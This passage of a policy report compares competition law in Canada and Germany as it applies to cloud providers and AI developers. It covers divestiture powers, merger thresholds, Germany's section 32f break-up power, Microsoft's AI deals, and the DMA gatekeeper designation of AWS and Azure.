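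Respondents also disagreed about whether existing law was sufficient. Several doubted that it could deal with AI-driven collusion, in which pricing software learns to keep prices high without any agreement between people. By contrast, the dispute over companies owning both cloud services and AI models was mainly about whether any harm existed. Most respondents favoured rules that apply to all technologies.

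The Bureau's own conclusions were brief. In its news release on the report, the Competition Bureau (2025) said that investment by large incumbents was an area to monitor, because they might use their market power to stifle competition. The Bureau also said it "remains to be seen" whether existing laws can effectively address anti-competitive conduct that AI makes easier. The Commissioner of Competition had made the first point more strongly in a September 2024 speech, published in the Government of Canada's *Canada's Competition Summit 2024* (2024), which warned that competition is at risk when a handful of technology giants have so much control.

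Several respondents asked the Bureau to carry out a market study and suggested topics including partnerships and the links between layers. For such a study, it could ask the Federal Court to order companies to provide information, which would supply evidence that the consultation could not. Its next consultation, on algorithmic pricing, ran from June to August 2025, and the Competition Bureau (2026) published a report on the responses in January 2026.

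### What Canadian law allows

Neither the discussion paper nor the two summaries of the responses mentions separating cloud from models. Canadian law nevertheless allows divestiture in situations besides merger review. The Bureau cannot order a divestiture itself and has to apply to the Competition Tribunal, a specialised court. The Government of Canada's *Competition Act* (1985), as amended up to March 2026, gives the Tribunal three possible grounds for ordering one.

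| Section | What it covers | When the Tribunal may order a sale |
|---|---|---|
| 79 | Abuse of a dominant position | Anti-competitive acts have already harmed competition substantially, and a ban on them is unlikely to restore it |
| 90.1 | Agreements, normally between competitors | The agreement has already harmed competition substantially, and a milder order is unlikely to restore it |
| 92 | Mergers | A completed merger harms competition substantially or is likely to |

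Section 92 could cover some partnerships. Canada's definition of a merger includes acquiring a "significant interest" in the business of a competitor, supplier or customer (International Competition Network, 2021), so a cloud provider's minority stake in a developer might qualify. The Tribunal can dissolve a completed merger or order the sale of assets or shares to restore competition to the level that would have prevailed without the merger.

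Recent amendments make some mergers easier to challenge. The Tribunal must now presume that a merger is harmful if it increases market concentration enough, unless the companies prove otherwise. The Tribunal measures concentration with an index, the sum of the squares of all market shares. The presumption applies if the merger raises this index by more than 100 and either the index exceeds 1,800 or the merging companies together have over 30% of the market. When companies with shares of 10% and 6% merge, the index rises by 2 × 10 × 6, or 120. When a cloud provider with 40% of the cloud market buys a developer that sells no cloud services, the index for the cloud market does not rise. The presumption would help the Bureau only if the two companies also had competing models with large enough market shares. Otherwise, the Bureau would have to prove foreclosure from the facts.

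Section 90.1 suits partnerships better. The Government of Canada's 2024 amending act added the power to order a divestiture. The large cloud providers also make models, so their agreements with developers may well count as agreements between competitors. The definition of competitors also includes companies that would probably compete without the agreement. According to Mondaq's *Highlights of the New Competition Act and Pending Changes for Foreign Investment*, since 15 December 2024 the section has also covered agreements between companies that are not competitors, including exclusivity clauses, if a significant purpose of any part of the agreement is to reduce competition. Under the version in force from June 2025, private parties can also apply, with permission. But the section does not cover agreements solely between affiliated companies, so it could not be used to separate Google's cloud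 from Gemini.

Section 79 is the remaining option against a company that developed both businesses itself. The applicant would have to show that the company substantially controls a type of business in all or part of Canada. Since the recent amendments, the Tribunal can prohibit conduct that substantially harms competition without proof of specific anti-competitive acts, unless the harm results from superior competitive performance. A divestiture order still requires proof of both the acts and the harm, and it must interfere with the company's rights no more than necessary. If a cloud provider refused to serve competing developers, the Tribunal could order it to sell its model business only after concluding that banning the refusal was unlikely to restore competition.

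In *Chipping In*, a paper for the Canadian think tank C.D. Howe Institute, Schwanen (2026) argues against using such powers to break up AI companies. He believes breakups would sacrifice economies of scale and scope and could lower Canada's productivity. If a company controls something others cannot do without, he would have it share access or give customers more choice. He also finds the Bureau's October 2025 enforcement guidelines too broad and imprecise for companies to know what to expect.

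Schwanen sees little evidence that competition at the frontier is weak, and points to Oracle's rise in AI cloud services and to open models. But he also reports that data centres in North America have very little spare capacity, that rents have risen by about 67% in four years, and that owners often reserve space for their own AI or for long-term strategic clients. When capacity is this scarce, a cloud provider loses little by turning away a competing developer, which counts against the Chamber of Commerce's view that concern about compute was premature. Schwanen suggests, among other measures, a market for short-term computing capacity and regular surveys of smaller companies about the terms they have to accept. He thinks the Bureau should take a light approach to partnerships but, if it does investigate, should look at terms that make it hard for the smaller partner to leave.

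## Germany: merger reviews, a power to break up firms, and no AI market study

The Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, has not published a market study of generative AI or cloud computing. No sector inquiry (the German form of a market study) into either is known as of early December 2026. This matters because, since November 2023, the Bundeskartellamt has been able to follow a sector inquiry with binding orders and, as a last resort, break up a company that has done nothing illegal.

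### Statements on cloud, and a special law for the largest companies

In June 2025 the Bundeskartellamt invited experts and business representatives to a meeting on AI and competition. They discussed the danger that a few large digital companies would control key stages of the AI supply chain and that new dependencies would arise in cloud and data markets, according to the law firm Noerr's *Private enforcement against digital companies in Germany on the rise* (2026).

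In osna.fm's *Cloud Giants Face Antitrust Scrutiny*, the authority's president, Andreas Mundt, named AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure as the cloud providers with the most comprehensive services. The Bundeskartellamt was examining whether they exploit their position and whether their customers are locked in. No result of that examination is known. Nicolas (2026) writes in *Bundeskartellamt nimmt Apple und Amazon weiter ins Visier* that AI was a growing concern in the authority's annual report for 2025/26, but that the central cases were against Amazon, Apple, Google, Temu and Vodafone.

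The fullest German account of competition in AI comes from a different body, the Kommission Wettbewerb & Künstliche Intelligenz, a group of expert executives and academics that advised the economy ministry. Its final report is *KI, Wettbewerb & Wettbewerbsfähigkeit* (2026). Rupprecht Podszun, a law professor in Düsseldorf and one of the commission's three chairs, wrote a long commentary on the recommendations with three co-authors. The commentary does not represent the commission's view.

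Podszun and his co-authors put some hope in section 19a of the Act against Restraints of Competition (GWB), which gives the Bundeskartellamt a special power over the largest technology companies. Once the Bundeskartellamt has established that a company has paramount significance for competition across markets, it can prohibit particular practices, such as favouring the company's own products. It has established this for Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft, which include the owners of the three leading clouds. The status applies to the whole company, including its AI services. But the prohibitions take effect only when the Bundeskartellamt issues an order, and Podszun and his co-authors noted that by April 2026 it had not used the power specifically to open up competition in AI. They suggested using it against companies that bundle AI with existing products or withhold essential inputs.

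A recent decision against Amazon gives some idea of what such an order might look like. According to the law firm SZA's *Major Developments in German Competition Law in the First Half of 2026* (2026), Amazon had hidden or removed retailers' offers on its marketplace when it considered their prices too high. Amazon also sells there itself, as the e-commerce platform in the Korean case did. Amazon kept both the marketplace and its retail business, but the Bundeskartellamt ruled that it may control prices only in exceptional cases such as price gouging, and ordered it to give up €59 million in economic advantage.

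### Two Microsoft deals outside merger control

The Bundeskartellamt has also looked at several investments and partnerships of large digital companies. It could not review the competitive effects of two of the best known, Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and its hiring of almost all of the staff at Inflection AI, another American AI developer.

German merger control normally depends on the companies' turnover, which is a poor guide to the importance of a young AI company. Germany added a second test because the turnover rules had missed Facebook's purchases of WhatsApp and Instagram. Under this test, a deal worth more than €400 million can qualify even if the company being acquired has little turnover, as long as that company is substantially active in Germany. The Federal Court of Justice requires little activity, but it must exist at the time of the deal. Podszun and colleagues report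 that both Microsoft deals failed on this point, so the Bundeskartellamt never assessed whether they harmed competition.

A government draft of July 2026 would change the test. Under the draft, according to SZA, it would be enough that the target is expected to become substantially active in Germany within two years. The Bundeskartellamt had asked for a simpler test based on whether the deal has effects in Germany.

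The new rule would probably have made a difference to Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI in January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, when OpenAI's future business in Germany was easy to foresee. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, a forecast of that business would have been little more than a guess. The Inflection case is harder to judge, since a company that loses nearly all its staff may have no future business to predict. Much would depend on whether the Bundeskartellamt could count what those employees went on to build at Microsoft.

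The same draft would reduce how many deals companies have to notify. The worldwide turnover threshold would rise from €500 million to €750 million, and the two German thresholds from €50 million to €75 million and from €17.5 million to €20 million. The government says the thresholds balance control of economically important mergers against the work that reviews cause for companies and the authority. The Bundeskartellamt objected that higher German thresholds could leave a gap in its control of economic power.

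### Breaking up a company without a violation

Section 32f of the GWB, added in 2023, addresses markets that work badly even though nobody has broken the law. Jackson and Hogg called this type of instrument a market investigation. The Bundeskartellamt must carry out a sector inquiry and then establish a significant and lasting disturbance of competition before it can order measures. These can, for example, help new competitors enter the market or counter tacit collusion, in which large suppliers avoid competing without an explicit agreement. In *The Bundeskartellamt must finally make use of its new powers to intervene*, Bank (2026) describes breaking up companies with significant market power as the last resort.

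This makes section 32f a more plausible basis for separating cloud from models than the laws of Japan or Canada, which require a violation, a harmful agreement, a merger or very high market shares. The Bundeskartellamt would have to show a lasting disturbance of competition and explain why milder measures would not be enough. It could apply the power to a business that a company built itself, such as Gemini, which merger control cannot reach. Market power would probably be the easiest part of the case to prove, given what the Bundeskartellamt has already established about Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft under section 19a.

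The first attempt to use the power has gone badly. In March 2025, after a sector inquiry, the Bundeskartellamt opened a proceeding on fuel wholesaling. It focused on Argus Media and S&P Global, two services whose detailed, up-to-date price information might help fuel companies collude. When the Bundeskartellamt ordered them to provide information, they appealed. In April 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Düsseldorf decided that the services did not have to comply until it had ruled on the appeals.

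The court gave three reasons, according to SZA. It doubted that the Bundeskartellamt may issue binding requests for information at this stage. It also thought that price services, which do not trade in fuel, should not have to remedy a disturbance in the fuel market. And it thought it disproportionate to make them reveal who supplies their price information, since press law protects sources. The Bundeskartellamt has taken the dispute to the Federal Court of Justice and suspended the proceeding in the meantime.

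Only the first objection would be a serious obstacle in a cloud case. AWS, Microsoft and Google sell in the market the Bundeskartellamt would be examining, and they have no journalistic sources to protect. But if the Federal Court of Justice agrees that the Bundeskartellamt cannot demand information after a sector inquiry, the authority will have to collect everything during the inquiry, including the contracts between cloud providers and developers. Without the decisive documents, it would have a poor basis for a break-up.

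Parliament had meanwhile strengthened section 32f with effect from 1 April 2026, as part of a package against high fuel prices. The court extended its doubts to the new version. In its entry in the parliamentary lobbying register, *Befugnisse des Bundeskartellamts nach Sektoruntersuchungen* (2026), the industry association Bitkom objects to tightening the section in a fast-track procedure and calls for it to be repealed without replacement. Bank, writing for the campaign group Rebalance Now, wants the opposite and complains that the Bundeskartellamt has hardly used the power. The fuel case explains some of the delay, but not why there has been no inquiry into cloud computing, since an inquiry would come before any of the steps the court questioned.

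### The request to split off the cloud businesses

Fourteen civil society groups have asked for such an inquiry. Foxglove's *Germany competition regulator says its "crucial to identify potential abuses"* describes their submission, which the British campaign organisation coordinated with 13 German and international groups, including the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (Society for Civil Rights). They argued that AI developers depend on Microsoft, Amazon and, to a lesser extent, Google for computing capacity, and that these companies could use their control of the cloud to dominate generative AI as well.

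The groups named three measures that could follow the inquiry. The first would require Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet to split off their cloud services. The second would separate the ownership of foundation models from the ownership of platforms such as Azure. The third would require developers to make their generative AI work on all the large companies' platforms. The first two are forms of structural separation, and the first goes further because it would also separate the cloud businesses from Amazon's shops and Microsoft's office software, which have little to do with AI models.

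These are the clearest proposals for separation in any of the four countries, though the groups presented them as options that would depend on the inquiry. Foxglove's account relies mainly on the providers' size and the developers' dependence on them, and gives no example of a developer that a cloud provider turned away or overcharged. Prices and contract terms are confidential, so the groups could hardly have collected much of this evidence themselves, but a sector inquiry could obtain it.

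The Bundeskartellamt told the German press that smaller competitors could become dependent on access to cloud services and data, or locked into particular ecosystems. It therefore called it "crucial now to identify potential abuses at an early stage". It did not promise a sector inquiry, and the published reply does not mention separation. Looking for abuses also implies cases against individual companies, whereas section 32f is meant for problems that exist without an abuse.

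### What the expert commission recommended

In its April 2026 report, the expert commission recommended that the German government support the enforcement of section 19a and of the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA). It also recommended making cloud providers "gatekeepers" under the DMA, which are companies that have to follow special rules because other businesses depend on them to reach users. The whole commission adopted these recommendations, but much of the detail comes only from Podszun and colleagues.

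| Subject | Adopted by the commission | Added in the commentary |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers | Name gatekeepers on qualitative criteria and adapt their duties to cloud and AI | Use duties on data portability now, and adapt those on interoperability, tying and self-preferencing |
| Partnerships, minority stakes and the hiring of whole teams | Review them more closely and define new ways in which they can harm competition | Count a target's expected activity in Germany, and introduce a transaction-value test in EU merger law |
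| Power to call in any deal for review | No recommendation | Reports that the commission did not support it |
| Sale of cloud or model businesses | No recommendation | No proposal |

Like Korea's authority, the expert commission worried about partnerships that merger control misses. A call-in power would let the Bundeskartellamt choose to review such deals, even below the thresholds. The main objection was that companies could no longer predict which deals they would have to defend. The commentary's alternative, a forecast of activity in Germany, is narrower but gives companies a rule they can apply in advance.

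Podszun and colleagues support the recommendations with more figures on cloud than the Japanese and Korean summaries give. They put AWS's share of the European cloud market at about 30%, Azure's at 25% and Google Cloud's at 15%. European providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2025. The commentary cites the British competition authority's finding that few customers change provider, and that those who use several clouds usually spend most of their money on one. The reasons include the software that a customer may have to rewrite for another cloud and the fees that providers charge for moving data out. The EU's Data Act bans switching charges from January 2027, and AWS and Google have already dropped their fees for moving data. Critics say the act does not deal with bundling and discounts.

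This is good evidence of switching costs, but it concerns cloud customers in general. On AI developers, the commentary relies mainly on the partnerships, which it says tie leading models to particular clouds, bring the models' users to those clouds and help cloud providers steer customers towards their own or their partners' AI. It gives no case of a provider refusing capacity to a competing developer. Some of its examples also fit a less worrying interpretation. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI, but Amazon had announced a $50 billion investment in OpenAI, and OpenAI had agreed to buy $100 billion worth of computing from AWS. These deals may make OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft, although it still depends on the largest cloud providers.

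Two members of the commission work for companies that could gain from stricter rules for the American providers. Ferri Abolhassan heads T-Systems, a Deutsche Telekom company that says it has built an AI computing centre for German industry, and Deepa Gautam-Nigge works for SAP, which has about 2% of the European cloud market. Their positions are a reason to be cautious about recommendations that combine competition policy with support for European industry, though they do not make the market shares wrong.

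### Cloud providers under the Digital Markets Act

The European Commission, not the Bundeskartellamt, enforces the DMA. The DMA's list of services has included cloud computing from the start, but by November 2025 the Commission had not designated any cloud provider as a gatekeeper for it. One reason is that the numerical test of 45 million end users and 10,000 business users suits consumer platforms better than a service on which other companies run their software. That month, the Commission opened investigations into whether AWS and Azure should qualify anyway because of their importance.

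On 25 June 2026 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that AWS and Azure should be designated as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act. The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026) reported that they fell short of the criteria for users and revenue but were the two largest cloud providers in the EU. Euronews' *Brussels tightens rules on US cloud providers in tech sovereignty push* (2026) linked the decision to Europe's wish to depend less on American technology, which the German expert commission shared.

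The European Commission aimed to decide by 18 November 2026 whether to name AWS and Azure as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), but no final decision is known. *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that a draft was ready. On 24 November, however, the German newspaper Handelsblatt still expected the procedure to take some months, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *EU will Google Cloud künftig strenger regulieren*. *EU-Kommission will AWS und Azure als Gatekeeper zusätzliche Pflichten auferlegen* (Dobler, 2026) reported on 30 November that the Commission wanted additional duties for AWS and Azure. On 6 December, *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA* (Pritchard, 2026) cited a Reuters report that the designation was coming.

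The European Commission plans to open a procedure on Google Cloud only after it has finished with AWS and Azure and has examined whether the DMA works for cloud markets. Insiders told Handelsblatt that the rules would not apply to Google Cloud before 2028. Google, the only one of the three providers that trains its leading model entirely in house, would thus remain outside the rules the longest.

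Podszun and colleagues identify three existing duties that could matter for cloud gatekeepers. A provider may not use its business customers' data to compete with them, which would help developers who fear that their cloud provider is learning from their work. It may not restrict users from switching between software applications, and it must let customers take their data to another cloud free of charge. Other duties would first need adapting to cloud services, namely the bans on tying and self-preferencing, the duty to make services work with those of competitors, and the requirement of fair terms of access.

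None of these duties would force a company to sell anything. The commentary says that portability and interoperability would "entflechten" (disentangle) the close technical and commercial ties between a provider's cloud and its AI services. The related noun, Entflechtung, can mean the break-up of a company in German competition law. Here, the provider would keep both businesses, but customers could combine one company's cloud with another's model.

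Enforcement could still be slow. The European Commission aims to complete non-compliance cases against gatekeepers within 12 months, but by April 2026 it had not closed one that quickly. Two cases against Alphabet had been open for more than 25 months. Podszun and colleagues point out that the Bundeskartellamt could act under section 19a before the EU adapts the DMA. Since Alphabet is already on the Bundeskartellamt's list, the authority might also be able to deal with Google Cloud before 2028, if the courts accept that the German law can apply alongside the DMA.
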